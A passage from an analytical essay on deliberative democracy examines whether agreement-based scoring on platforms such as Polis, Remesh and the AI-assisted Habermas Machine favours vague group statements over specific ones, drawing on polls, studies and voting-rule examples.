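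Between 94.7% and 98.0% of voters agreed with each principle. Agreement on the particular cases never reached 90%, and on six of the ten statements both towns were closer to an even split than to unanimity.

Voters agreed that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy. A rule that only taxpayers may vote in city referendums on tax-funded projects breaks this principle. Highly educated voters gave the most democratic answers overall, but 75.8% of them in Ann Arbor and 81.5% in Tallahassee supported the rule. Voters also agreed that people in a minority should be free to try to win majority support, yet 42.0% of Tallahassee voters said the city should not allow a Black person to run for mayor.

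The general principle here entails the particular case, whereas S entails M, so these results only seem to show that agreement rises as statements become vaguer. If every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, then so should citizens who pay no tax. Consistent people who took the principle literally would therefore agree with the particular case at least as often as with the principle, but the voters agreed with the particular case less often.

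They probably took the principle as an ideal with unstated exceptions, in which case it rules out very little. Prothro and Grigg similarly infer that voters who supported free speech in general but not for Communists were expressing a dislike of Communists rather than of free speech. How much a sentence seems to commit people to may therefore depend on both what it entails and whether it brings a hard case to mind. For example, S makes people think of a £15 wage bill, whereas M does not.

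A later poll, UMass Lowell Center for Public Opinion's *Citizen Attitudes about Democratic Values and American Democracy*, asked 1,000 American adults in 2017 about two of the same principles. Only 62% agreed that people in the minority should be free to try to win majority support, and 75% agreed that voters should choose public officials by majority vote. This does not show that support had collapsed since 1960, because the samples were very different and the new poll let people answer "neither agree nor disagree". On the two principles, 29% and 16% respectively chose that answer, and 86% and 88% of those who took a side agreed. A bland statement like N could lose agreement in the same way if people have a neutral option.

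In this poll too, people supported the general principle more than a specific case. While 78% agreed with free speech for all, whatever a person's views, only 48% said that colleges should let controversial figures speak on campus. Naming a speaker did not reduce support further. Support was 54% whether the question mentioned the conservative activist Ann Coulter or the liberal activist Michael Moore, though with about 320 people per version, the rise from 48% could be chance. Extra detail can move people in opposite directions and leave the total almost unchanged. With Coulter as the example, support rose from 53% to 72% among Republicans and fell from 49% to 44% among Democrats.

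### How platforms score agreement

On Polis, an online deliberation platform, people write short comments about a topic and vote to agree, disagree or pass on the comments of others. Software then sorts participants with similar votes into opinion groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* sets out how Polis scores a comment. For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a member agrees with the comment as

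(number who agree + 1) / (number of votes + 2)

and then multiplies the estimates for all the groups. The added 1 and 2 give a group with no votes an estimate of one half. Because the score is a product, a small group that is united against a comment can keep its score low even if everyone else agrees with it. This is meant to prevent a "tyranny of the majority".

Remesh, a similar platform, usually works with groups that the organisers define in advance. According to *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026), it scores a statement by the lowest agreement rate among the groups. Both platforms look for "bridging" statements, which people who normally disagree can all accept.

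Suppose that group A has 50 people who mostly favour a higher minimum wage and group B has 50 who mostly oppose one. The table gives these scores for S, M and N, without Polis's small correction for low vote counts.

| Version | Agree in group A | Agree in group B | Agree overall | Polis score | Remesh score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 90% | 20% | 55% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| M | 96% | 50% | 73% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
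| N | 96% | 94% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.94 |

N wins easily under both rules. S scores badly by design, since four fifths of group B reject it. But N would get the same high score whether it expressed real agreement between the groups or merely gave them nothing to disagree about.

This tendency does not depend on the details of either formula. According to Blair and colleagues, part of what bridging means is that one statement is more bridging than another if it has all of the other's supporters and some more. Consistent people who agree with S also agree with M, so any score that meets this condition will favour M if anyone agrees with M but not S.

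Blair and colleagues propose two new scores that don't rely on a single division into groups. Both treat every other comment as a possible dividing line and measure how well the comment being scored does on each side of it. The scores still rise with wider approval, regardless of a comment's content. To address this, Blair and colleagues suggest that moderators or language models could rate how substantial each comment is and give platitudes less weight. However, the weight applies to a comment's role as a dividing line. A platitude would count for less in the scoring of other comments, but its own score would not directly fall.

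A rule that favours empty statements can select one only if somebody has written it, so the winner also depends on which comments people submit. Blair and colleagues applied three scores, a version of the Polis score and two new ones, to a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, with 339 voters and 54 comments. The top comment under the Polis score predicted that customers would have to pay more, and 59% of those who voted on it approved. Under one of the new scores, the top comment said that no business should pay less than a livable wage (63%), and under the other, it called the policy a good but imperfect start on income inequality (72%). None of these comments proposes a figure of its own, but none is as empty as N.

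### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, collected both agreement ratings and rankings for the same statements. They worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations, from April to July 2024. They first held separate dialogues with Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. About 120 people from the three groups then took part in a four-step joint dialogue.

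1. Participants answered open questions on Remesh and voted on some of one another's answers. Software estimated the votes they had not cast.
2. The organisers selected answers with high agreement in every group. They added others that did well under the method behind Community Notes on X, which separates a statement's general appeal from its appeal to one side.
3. A language model turned the selected answers into short collective statements, which native speakers then reviewed. Its instructions told it to be concise but not vague.
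4. Participants rated their agreement with each final statement on a five-point scale and ranked the statements against one another.

The table gives results for five demands to world leaders and five messages to residents of the region. "Lowest agreement" is the share who agreed or strongly agreed in the least favourable group. The runoff rank comes from repeatedly eliminating the statement with the fewest first places. The points score is the average number of points per participant, with 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on. Both ranking measures give the three groups equal weight.

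| Statement | Lowest agreement | Runoff rank | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **To world leaders** | | | |
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% | 1 | 0.88 |
| Recognise both sides' trauma | 90% | 2 | 0.27 |
| International fund for a comprehensive solution | 93% | 3 | 0.33 |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | 94% | 4 | 0.29 |
| Global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% | 5 | 0.31 |
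| **To residents** | | | |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 1 | 0.50 |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% | 2 | 0.47 |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% | 3 | 0.49 |
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% | 4 | 0.43 |
| Regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 5 | 0.20 |

Of the five demands to world leaders, the ceasefire demand came fourth on agreement but was ranked first by far the most often. A participant who did not rank it first could add at most half a point to its score, so its score of 0.88 means that at least three quarters of participants ranked it first, with the groups weighted equally. With that weighting, it would beat every other demand head to head, which makes it the Condorcet winner.

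The differences in agreement are too small to matter much. In a group of 40, one person changes the agreement rate by 2.5 percentage points, so the gap between 92% and 94% is about one person. The figures imply that at least about 60% of each group agreed with all five demands. Only the rankings could show which statements these people cared about most and which they merely accepted.

Among the messages to residents, the one on self-determination had the highest agreement but came fourth in the runoff. The call to end the occupation had the lowest agreement, 84%, but came second in the runoff and a close third on points. A statement could evidently rank high even if somewhat fewer people agreed with it than with the others.

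Konya and colleagues did not score how specific the statements were, but the wording suggests no consistent link between specificity and support. The ceasefire demand is among the most concrete in its list, since people could check whether both parts had happened. The winning message to residents, which condemns violence and promotes human dignity, is among the least specific in its list. "Recognise both sides' trauma" also asks for little, and it came last among the demands on both agreement and points. Its second place in the runoff is weaker evidence of support than it seems, because the demands other than the ceasefire together received at most a quarter of the first places.

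Konya and colleagues nevertheless warn that methods based only on agreement may have "a natural bias towards anodyne statements". They observe that different groups agree more easily on abstract statements than on concrete ones, but that a statement may need to be concrete to serve as the basis for a peace agreement. They recommend combining bridging scores with an automated measure of concreteness. Their warning is a judgment from experience, and their final vote could not test it well because earlier steps had already removed statements with low agreement.

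The rankings also do not compare levels of commitment. A person who ranks a ceasefire above an international fund probably considers the ceasefire more urgent. To test commitment, the project would have needed several versions of one demand, such as an immediate ceasefire, an end to the fighting in the coming months, and a call for leaders to take the suffering seriously.

### Scoring quality apart from support

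In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of a statement separately from its support. Agora is a platform on which people practise writing policies that others can accept. The researchers recorded interviews with 90 Americans, and a language model used each transcript to predict how strongly that person would support a new proposal. Forty-four students drafted and revised policies on the minimum wage and on hiring domestic workers, with a $50 bonus for those whose proposals got the most support. Some students could hear interviewees explain their views, while the others saw only the distribution of predicted support.

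The scoring guide rates a statement's specificity from 0 to 3:

- 0: "We should make the economy better."
- 1: "Minimum wage should be raised."
- 2: "Raise the minimum wage to $15."
- 3: a rise to $18 with a named tax to fund it and payments to small businesses.

On this scale, N would probably score 0, M 1 and S at least 2. A statement can also earn up to 2 points for justification and 1 for acknowledging other perspectives. The three parts count equally toward the total quality score, and an irrelevant or nonsensical statement gets zero. According to the guide, an ambiguous statement such as "the wage should be fair" may have high support but low quality. This is an instruction to the scorer, and the study did not measure support for that sentence.

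Predicted support rose from near 50% to about 70–75% in both groups of students. Those who could hear the interviewees wrote statements with an average quality of 0.46, compared with 0.35 for the others (p = 0.053). Ravi and colleagues conclude that quality and popularity are not equivalent. But about four fifths of the difference in quality came from acknowledging other perspectives, and specificity was almost the same in both groups (1.68 and 1.57), so the comparison provides little evidence on whether specific statements lose support.

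Some students found that vagueness helped them win support. One without access to the interviews described adding words that "kind of mask the meaning of the statement itself". Another, who had access, said, "the less you say, it seems better." But the students did not go all the way to N, even though their bonus depended only on support. Their drafts on the minimum wage averaged about 2 out of 3 for specificity, the level of a proposal with a definite figure.

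Ravi and colleagues do not report a correlation between specificity and support. Any such correlation would also depend on the language model, whose predictions matched the interviewees' stated positions 82% of the time on the two starting proposals. That figure does not measure how well the model predicts reactions to a change from "$15" to "a fair wage".

### Ambiguity and measured support

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether ambiguous statements win broader agreement, which they expected because ambiguity can postpone disputes about particular cases. They found no such relation in data from two large public discussions. Ambiguity appeared to soften strong agreement without winning over opponents.

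Their measure asks several raters whether a policy permits a particular case and whether it prohibits that case. From these answers they calculate x, the average probability that a rater would judge the case to be allowed. The ambiguity of the policy for that case is

4x(1 − x)

which is 0 when all raters give the same definite answer and 1 when their combined verdict is evenly split. The average over all cases gives the policy's ambiguity. Language models wrote the cases and played the raters for the public discussions. In a separate test on university speech policies, the simulated scores correlated substantially with scores from human raters.

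Ambiguity in this sense differs from a low level of commitment. Suppose raters judge whether N permits a government to freeze the minimum wage. If they all say it does, because N does not forbid the freeze, x is 1 and the ambiguity is 0. If they all say N neither permits nor prohibits the freeze, x is 0.5 and the ambiguity is 1. The same empty statement could therefore get the lowest or the highest possible ambiguity score, depending on whether raters treat whatever it does not forbid as permitted.

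The result does not contradict the warning by Konya and colleagues, because a statement can be bland without being ambiguous. For example, "Nobody should attack a hospital" is clear in most cases and still easy for opposing sides to accept. Three of the colleagues who gave the warning, Konya, Thorburn and Bakker, also worked on the ambiguity study.

The shift from strong agreement to agreement is more suggestive. If supporters of £15 strongly agreed with S but only agreed with M, they would probably also rank S above M. However, Dong and colleagues compared different statements, and people may feel less strongly about the ambiguous ones for other reasons, such as their subject.

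### What paired rankings would add

None of these agreement figures can show where people's peaks lie. In the example with groups A and B, agreement rises from 55% for S to 73% for M and 95% for N. Since S entails M, consistent people who agree with S also agree with M, so agreement would rise from S to M even if everyone who agreed with S ranked it first. In that case, S would beat both M and N by at least 55 votes to 45, despite having the lowest score on both platforms. With the same agreement figures, M would win instead if enough of those 55 people preferred it.

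Ratings on a five-point scale contain a little more information than yes-or-no votes, because a person who rates S above M probably prefers S. But many people will give both versions the same rating, and the result could depend on those ties.

Researchers could fill the gap by asking each participant whether they agree with S, M and N, and then having them rank the statements by choosing between them in pairs. Remesh already collects both agreement votes and choices between pairs of statements, so the main change would be to pair different wordings of one claim. To check whether rating the statements first affects the choices, researchers could have half of the participants choose first.

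The agreement answers would show who supports £15. The choices would show what share of those supporters prefer S to M (φ in the formula for the vote share of S) and what share of everyone else does (ε). The choices would also show how many people put M last, and combining them with the agreement answers would show whether those people mostly support £15 or mostly oppose any rise.

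## Rankings of machine-written group statements

Agreement scores favour wide claims because people judge each statement alone. With the Habermas Machine, people rank several drafts of one group statement, so the data come closer to preferences over S, M and N. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 participants.

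### How the machine chooses a statement

The system has two language models, one that drafts statements and one that predicts which drafts each person would prefer. A group of about five people follows six steps to discuss a policy question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each participant privately writes an opinion, usually with reasons. The average length is 65 words.
2. The first model drafts candidate group statements from these opinions.
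3. The second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings.
4. Participants rate and rank several statements chosen in this way, and the same voting rule picks one.
5. Each participant privately criticises that statement. The machine uses the criticisms to write revised statements, which participants also rate and rank.
6. Participants choose between the winner of the first round and the winner of the second.

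In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), each simulated election starts with 16 drafts, and participants rank the winners of four such elections. People therefore see only drafts that a model predicts their group will like. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers these preferences instead of asking people for them. If the model predicts that every draft containing "£15" will lose, nobody can vote on that figure.

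The drafts may also be too alike in their level of commitment. A later essay on the system, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), says that the drafts should ideally cover a diverse set of possible group opinions, but drafts can express different opinions at the same level of commitment. For example, "the wage should rise soon", "the wage should stay roughly where it is" and "the wage should depend more on age" conflict, but none of them contains a figure.

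### The Schulze rule

The simulated elections and the participants' own votes both use the Schulze rule, which elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. It also picks a winner when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose 100 people rank the three versions as follows:

- 40 people rank them S, M, N.
- 35 people rank them M, N, S.
- 25 people rank them N, S, M.

S beats M by 65 votes to 35, M beats N by 75 to 25, and N beats S by 60 to 40. The Schulze rule compares chains of wins by the weakest win in each. S reaches N through M with a weakest win of 65 votes, while N beats S directly with only 60, so S finishes above N. M reaches S through N with a weakest win of 60, while S beats M directly with 65, so S also finishes above M and wins the election.

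Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule under which very similar drafts do not split the vote. Suppose the machine writes three wordings of M, and 60 people prefer all three to S while the other 40 prefer S to all three. If only first places counted, the 60 might divide equally among the three wordings, and S would win with 40 votes. Under the Schulze rule, a wording of M wins because each one beats S by 60 to 40.

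By the same logic, the machine cannot improve N's chances by writing it ten times. The winner's level of commitment depends on which levels are on the ballot, and hardly at all on how many drafts each level has. Chooi and colleagues warn, however, that this holds only if every voter treats the similar drafts as interchangeable, and that small differences between them can still change the result.

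### Machine and human mediators

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, with one member of each group serving as the mediator. The mediators received training and a large bonus for each statement the group preferred. In each round, the other members saw one statement from the machine and one from the mediator. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly and rated them higher in quality.

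Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, judged the machine's statements to be clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their judgements showed no reliable difference between the two kinds of statement in how fairly they summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

The less informative statements did not win, which suggests that people don't simply like empty statements. The mediators could also have written something as bland as N, and the bonus gave them a reason to if they thought it would win. Neither they nor the machine seems to have found that the emptiest statement was the best.

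But the machine's statements were also clearer and more logical, and either quality could have won votes. The judges may have used "informative" to mean something other than how many answers a statement excludes. A paragraph that explains the case for and against £15 tells the reader a lot without excluding any wage.

Length raises a similar problem. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, and longer statements tended to do better. The machine's statements still received stronger endorsement after an adjustment for length. A preference for longer statements also seems to be evidence against a preference for empty ones, since each added claim rules something out. However, a writer can add words that weaken a claim, such as "unless the economy slows" or "although others disagree". S, M and N have 11, 10 and 10 words, so their lengths are almost no guide to their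 levels of commitment.

### Revised statements and people's own words

In three sets of groups, participants chose the revised winner over the initial one in 68%, 64% and 66% of final comparisons. They might have preferred it only because it came later and they had worked on it. To check this, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which 245 people wrote criticisms and then ranked new statements. The machine received the criticisms as input for some of these statements but not for others. Participants gave higher ranks to the statements that used the criticisms, so the content of the revisions mattered.

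The revisions may have made the statements more specific or less so. Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place each opinion and statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree" with the policy. The minority made up 29% of a group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the revisions moved the statements towards the minority's position.

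This line shows a statement's direction but not its level of commitment. If some people want the minimum wage to stay at £11 and others want £15, a definite call for £13 and a paragraph sympathetic to both sides could fall at the same point in the middle. A revised statement could win because it added a concrete answer to an objection, or because it dropped the claim that caused the objection.

After each round, participants also said whether the final group statement or their own original opinion better expressed their current view. They chose the group statement in 66.6% of rounds and their own opinion in 33.3%. They reported no change of view in 60.3% of rounds. Because 66.6% and 60.3% add up to more than 100%, participants must have chosen the group statement without having changed their view in at least about 27% of rounds.

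This is some evidence that people will give up their own wording for a shared one. However, they had written their opinions in five minutes, and the group statement was probably longer and better written. We also don't know that their own opinions were more specific. Someone who wrote "pay should go up" may have preferred a group statement because it gave a figure.

None of these comparisons varied the level of commitment while keeping the claim the same. Even the minimum wage session of a 200-person online citizens' assembly does not fill this gap. Support for raising the wage grew from 77% to 85%, but raising the wage is a position like M, and the figures do not measure how many people would have accepted £15.

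The machine's public training data include participants' rankings, but no one appears to have published a reanalysis of them by the drafts' level of commitment. Researchers could show each ranked draft to new raters, ask which policies it allows, and check whether drafts that allow fewer policies rank higher within the same group. They would need to adjust for length and for the side each draft takes. This would still be weaker evidence than an experiment, because drafts that differ in commitment also differ in their arguments.

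### How well a statement captures a person's view

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) looked for five statements that would together represent a population, rather than one statement for everybody. They surveyed 100 US residents about abortion and used a procedure based on a language model to turn the answers into five statements. Another 100 residents then rated how well each statement captured their own view, on a seven-point scale from "very poorly" to "exceptionally".

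Fish and colleagues assigned the 100 participants to statements, 20 to each, to maximize the average rating. Of the participants, 54 felt that their assigned statement captured their view "exceptionally" and 30 "excellently". Only one gave a rating below "well".

The high ratings depend on having five statements to choose from. Across all the statements participants rated, including five from a simpler method, the average rating was 2.74 out of 6, slightly below "well". The 84% figure therefore shows that most people could find a statement close to their view among the five, not that 84% would accept any one of them.

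The survey said an ideal summary captures all of a person's thoughts, includes their reasons and is "concrete and actionable". These instructions should favour statements like S. But the five statements take a clear direction and leave the details vague. One says that abortion should be legal only "under specific circumstances", without naming them. Another would allow it after rape or incest "within an early timeframe", without defining the timeframe. People can evidently feel well represented by a statement like M when they aren't offered a more specific version of it.

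One pair of statements comes close to a test of S against M. The simpler method produced a statement that would ban abortion except when the mother's life is at risk or after rape or incest. This is a more specific version of the "specific circumstances" statement, though the two also differ in tone and reasoning. Fish and colleagues remark that the people assigned to the more specific version seemed slightly less satisfied than those assigned to the other statements.

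The named exceptions may not be the reason. The simpler method also produced a statement that would ban all abortions, so it had to assign 40 people to two strongly anti-abortion statements, and some of those people probably held milder views. But all 100 participants rated both versions, and their responses are public, so researchers could compare each person's two ratings.

### Two specific statements or one shared one

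In an appendix, Fish and colleagues give an example with two people. Each person values their own specific statement at 3, the other person's at 0 and a less specific shared statement at 2. The numbers are invented, but this kind of preference is plausible. Each person's peak is at their own specific view, and the shared statement is an acceptable second choice.

When there is room for two statements, Fish and colleagues think each person should get their own specific statement. Other methods of choosing a set add up a person's ratings for all the statements in it. By that count, two shared statements would be worth 4 to each person, while the two specific ones would be worth 3. Fish and colleagues reject this approach because it would lead to "vague, inoffensive statements" that reveal little about what people think.

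With the same values, the choice of rule can change which single statement is chosen for the group. Suppose 55 of 100 people value S at 3 and M at 2, while the other 45 value S at 0 and M at 2. S wins a head-to-head vote by 55 to 45, but M has the higher average value, 2 against 1.65.

Fish and colleagues' procedure searches for the statement whose r-th best rating is highest, where r is the number of people in the group that the statement should satisfy. When r is 55, S wins with a rating of 3, but when r is 56, M wins because S's 56th-best rating is 0. When r equals the size of the group, the procedure searches for what they call the "lowest common denominator".

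In the abortion survey, each statement had to suit only about 20 people out of 100, so it could be more specific than one that had to suit everyone.

### How the wording of the question can move the peak

Tessler and colleagues asked people to rank statements by how much they agreed with them, while Fish and colleagues asked how well a statement captured their view. The same person could reasonably give different answers to these questions. The table shows which version would probably score highest, assuming everyone accepts N.

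| The person's view | Highest on agreement | Highest on capturing their view |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that the wage should be £15 | S, M and N tie | S |
| Wants a rise but has no figure in mind | M and N tie | M |
| Wants £14 | M and N tie | S or M |
| Wants no rise | N | None fits well |

N is first or tied for first on agreement in every row, even though it doesn't best capture anyone's view. When people must rank the statements without ties, they need something other than agreement to separate N from M. A supporter of £15 might put the fullest statement first or the one that seems safest, and the instructions could easily influence which they choose.

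A third wording would be "Which statement should the group adopt?" Someone certain of £15 might then choose M to try to keep the group together. This wording is the closest to what a real vote decides, and its answers could differ from both columns of the table. A study that asks only how well S, M and N capture people's views could therefore find more peaks at S than a vote would.

### Rankings predicted by models

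Some researchers use language models to predict how people would rate or rank statements. These predictions can show how a voting rule behaves, but they are not evidence of what people prefer.

Models may have their own bias towards vague statements. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, observed that language models tend to rate short, generic statements more favourably. To correct for this, they have a model give each statement two scores from 1 to 6. Agreement is how far a person would accept the details of the statement. Specificity is how many of the details in the person's own opinion appear in the statement. The value of the statement is then

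agreement − c × (6 − specificity) / 5

where c sets how much a lack of detail counts against it.

Suppose a person leans towards £15 with some doubt, and the model scores their agreement at 5 for S and 6 for M and N, and specificity at 6 for S, 4 for M and 2 for N. If c is 0, M and N tie for first place. If c is 1, the value that Boehmer and colleagues use, M scores 5.6, N 5.2 and S 5. S comes first once c is above 2.5. The position of the peak therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of c, just as it depends partly on J in the guessing model.

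Specificity in this sense also differs from level of commitment. If a person's whole opinion is that the wage should go up, M contains every detail of that opinion and scores 6, even though M does not specify a figure.

Boehmer and colleagues checked their predictions against the votes of 51 people on Polis. For 84% of them, the model gave higher average scores to comments they had voted for than to comments they had voted against. Like the accuracy figure for Agora, this shows only that the model can often predict which side a person is on, not that it can predict whether they would rather sign S or M.

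In *Habermolt* (2026), AI agents representing users rank the candidate statements, and the Schulze rule picks the winner. The agents can also write candidates when they judge that an important position is missing, which could add a specific statement to the ballot. But if a hedged statement won, it might be because the agents share the bias that Boehmer and colleagues observed.

### A veto for minorities

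Chooi and colleagues object that the Schulze rule lets a slight majority override everyone else. They propose a test for common ground in which a coalition within the group can block a statement if all its members prefer enough of the alternatives. Smaller coalitions need a larger share of the alternatives. For example, a coalition of 30% of the group can block a statement if its members all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to that statement. The statements that no coalition can block form the proportional veto core.

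Suppose 51 people rank the versions S, M, N and 49 rank them N, M, S, with the three versions counting equally as alternatives. The Schulze rule picks S, which beats both rivals by 51 to 49. But the 49 can block S, because they prefer two thirds of the alternatives to it and a coalition of their size needs to prefer only 51%. The 51 can block N in the same way. No coalition can block M, the hedged version, so it is the only one in the core.

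When three versions have equal weight, a version is blocked if more than a third of the group ranks it last. If all rankings are single-peaked, nobody ranks M last, and M is blocked only if more than two thirds of the group rank S first or more than two thirds rank N first.

The test also depends on what the machine tends to write, because Chooi and colleagues weight each alternative by how often the machine would produce it. If 80% of drafts were like M and 10% each like S and N, any group of more than 10% of voters that ranked S last could block it. A model that tends to hedge would therefore make specific statements easier to veto. Chooi and colleagues stress that the mix of drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters.

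Chooi and colleagues used ChatGPT to write statements and to simulate the preferences of people with different backgrounds. In these simulations, the Schulze rule sometimes chose statements that were far from passing the test. These results show that the problem can arise, but not how often it would in a real group. They also do not show that the winning statements were too specific, since a minority could object to a statement's position at any level of commitment.

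### Whether the winning statements say enough

One criticism of the Habermas Machine is that its statements are too empty. The machine is designed to maximise the group's endorsement, which favours leaving out a disputed figure if including it would lose votes. Other criticism concerns the role of AI in deliberation. For example, *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation.

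The instructions Fish and colleagues gave their own model show how this could happen. The model had to include whatever everyone agreed on and leave out anything on which people fundamentally disagreed, unless it could find wording that suited them all. On the minimum wage, the resulting statement might say that full-time work should cover the cost of living, that small firms need time to adjust and that government should publish better evidence. This would be clear and fairly informative, but it would not say what should happen to the wage.

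Fish and colleagues also found that, in early tests, their model sometimes produced sentences that took no position, such as one that called abortion "a sensitive and controversial topic". They added a filter for these sentences, but it caught nothing in the main survey, so participants never rated a statement like N.

Tessler and colleagues reply to a broader version of the objection, that agreement may not be a good goal. They say that a group statement can reflect the range of opinions in the group instead of a single view. People may endorse it as the outcome of a fair process, even if it does not fully match what they think. The common ground may then consist of shared information that the group can use in later proposals.

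This reply changes the question that the statement answers. "Most of us want £15, but some of us fear job losses" is specific about what the group thinks but doesn't rule out any wage. A minister could learn from it where people stand, but not what they recommend. The reply also weakens the rankings as evidence about commitment. If people endorse a statement because the process was fair, their support does not show that they like its level of commitment.

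A better defence is that the outside judges found the machine's statements captured the majority's view better than the mediators' did, which would be surprising if the statements took no position. But a statement like M could get the same result. If most of a group wants £15, a call for a rise in the next few years conveys that the majority wants a rise, but not how large.

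## Testing rankings for a single peak

No study appears to have asked people to rank three or more levels of commitment for one claim. But researchers have measured how close other rankings, mostly of policies and candidates, come to having a single peak. Their results help show what a direct test of S, M and N would need.

### The chance baseline

Suppose someone ranks m versions of a statement whose order on an axis is fixed in advance. For the ranking to have a single peak, the version in last place must be at one end of the axis, since any other version would form a valley. The next-to-last version must be at one end of what remains, and so on until only first place is left. This gives two choices at each of m − 1 steps, so 2^(m−1) of the m! possible rankings are single-peaked.

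| Number of options | Single-peaked rankings | Share of all rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| 4 | 8 of 24 | 33% |
| 5 | 16 of 120 | 13% |
| 9 | 256 of 362,880 | 0.07% |

A test with five levels of commitment is therefore much harder to pass by luck than a test with three.

The usual measure for a group is the largest share of its members whose rankings are single-peaked on the same axis. List, Luskin and colleagues call this share "proximity to single-peakedness" in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). If four people in a group of five fit the best axis, the group's proximity is 0.8.

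Without ties, proximity cannot be lower than the chance rate in the table. Every ranking is single-peaked on the same fraction of all possible axes, so the axes fit that fraction of the group on average, and the best axis fits at least that many people. In a small group, choosing the best axis after seeing the rankings also inflates proximity. If 30 people ranked S, M and N at random, the best axis would fit about 75% of them on average.

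Fixing the axis in advance removes this inflation, but a high share can still mislead. Suppose 80 of 100 people rank N last, ten rank M last and ten rank S last. The commitment axis S, M, N fits 90 of them, but so does an axis with S in the middle. Both shares are high mostly because N is unpopular. The commitment axis fits better than the alternatives only if fewer people rank M last than rank either S or N last.

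Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, also count how many options a researcher would have to delete before everyone fits one axis. This count isn't useful for S, M and N, because deleting any one of them leaves two options, and any ranking of two options is single-peaked. With five levels, a researcher could use it to find that one badly worded statement causes most of the misfits.

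Boehmer and Schaar built 6,000 elections from real rankings, each with 30 voters and 15 options. Only 79 were fully single-peaked, and 77 of these came from weekly rankings of professional fighters, which change little from week to week. Rankings can therefore fit one axis because they are nearly identical. Most of the data came from sources such as sports results and music charts, so the low total is weak evidence about opinions.

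### Rankings before and after deliberation

List and colleagues measured proximity in nine Deliberative Polls covering 13 issues. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, spend a weekend discussing the topic in small groups and questioning experts, then answer the same questions again. The table shows the share of participants whose rankings fitted the best axis.

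| Issue | Options | Lowest possible share without ties | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing property-tax revenue, New Haven | 4 | 33% | 52% | 80% |
| Electricity policies, average of six Texas polls | 4 | 33% | 48% | 60% |
| Electricity goals, average of three Texas polls | 4 or 5 | 33% or 13% | 31% | 42% |
| New Haven airport | 3 | 67% | 77% | 81% |
| Australian head of state | 3 | 67% | 83% | 78% |
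| Changes to the British monarchy | 3 | 67% | 65% | 65% |

The share rose by an average of 10 percentage points across all 13 issues. It rose by an average of 13 points on the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention, and fell by 0.6 points on the three that had received a lot. The British figures are slightly below the minimum because some participants ranked some options as tied.

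The largest change, 29 points, was on whether towns around New Haven should share tax revenue. The options were full local control, voluntary agreements, state incentives to share and a state requirement to share. These form an obvious scale from no sharing to compulsory sharing, and that scale was the best axis both before and after the discussion. Of the participants with a recorded first choice, 62 of 120 chose one of the two middle options before the discussion and 95 of 130 did afterwards. However, the scale measures compulsion, and a voluntary agreement can be as definite a proposal as a state requirement.

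More agreement about the best option does not explain the results. List and colleagues measured this agreement as the sum of the squared shares of first choices, roughly the chance that two randomly chosen people have the same favourite. On average across issues, agreement fell slightly while proximity rose.

An experiment within the New Haven poll gives better evidence that discussion caused the change. Half of the participants discussed the airport first, and the other half revenue sharing. In each half, most or all of the rise on revenue sharing came while that group was discussing it.

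Proximity rose more among participants who knew more at the end. On the ten issues with enough factual questions to measure knowledge, it rose by an average of 15 points among the better-informed participants and 5 points among the rest. On the three prominent issues, it rose by 8 points among the better-informed and fell by 11 among the rest.

Proximity can fall without preferences becoming less orderly. In Australia, the middle option on the best axis changed from a directly elected president to one appointed by parliament. List and colleagues explain that many less-informed participants may have kept rankings that fitted the old axis but not the new one.

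These results suggest that a quick survey could underestimate how many people would have single-peaked rankings of S, M and N after a discussion. An underestimate is most likely on a topic they have rarely thought about. A group that has argued about low pay for a weekend may also see more clearly that M commits it to less than S.

### Whether people share a reason

List and colleagues suggest that discussion can lead people to see a choice along one dimension while still disagreeing about the best option. They call this meta-agreement. It has three steps: people settle on a dimension, agree where the options lie on it, and then form single-peaked rankings along it.

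Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, argue that these steps require far more agreement than they seem to. Someone who opposes the most productive policy will rarely defend their own choice as "the least productive". They need to appeal to another value, such as fairness, and everybody must accept that more productivity means less of that value. People must also agree on the facts, since they may not place the policies in the same order on a scale of productivity if they disagree about the policies' effects.

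For S, M and N, the two values might be clarity and unity. A supporter of S could say that a group should make its position clear, while a supporter of N could say that it should avoid a split. But someone else might think that N would split the group because campaigners would refuse to sign it. That person may agree that S is the clearest statement without accepting that clarity reduces unity.

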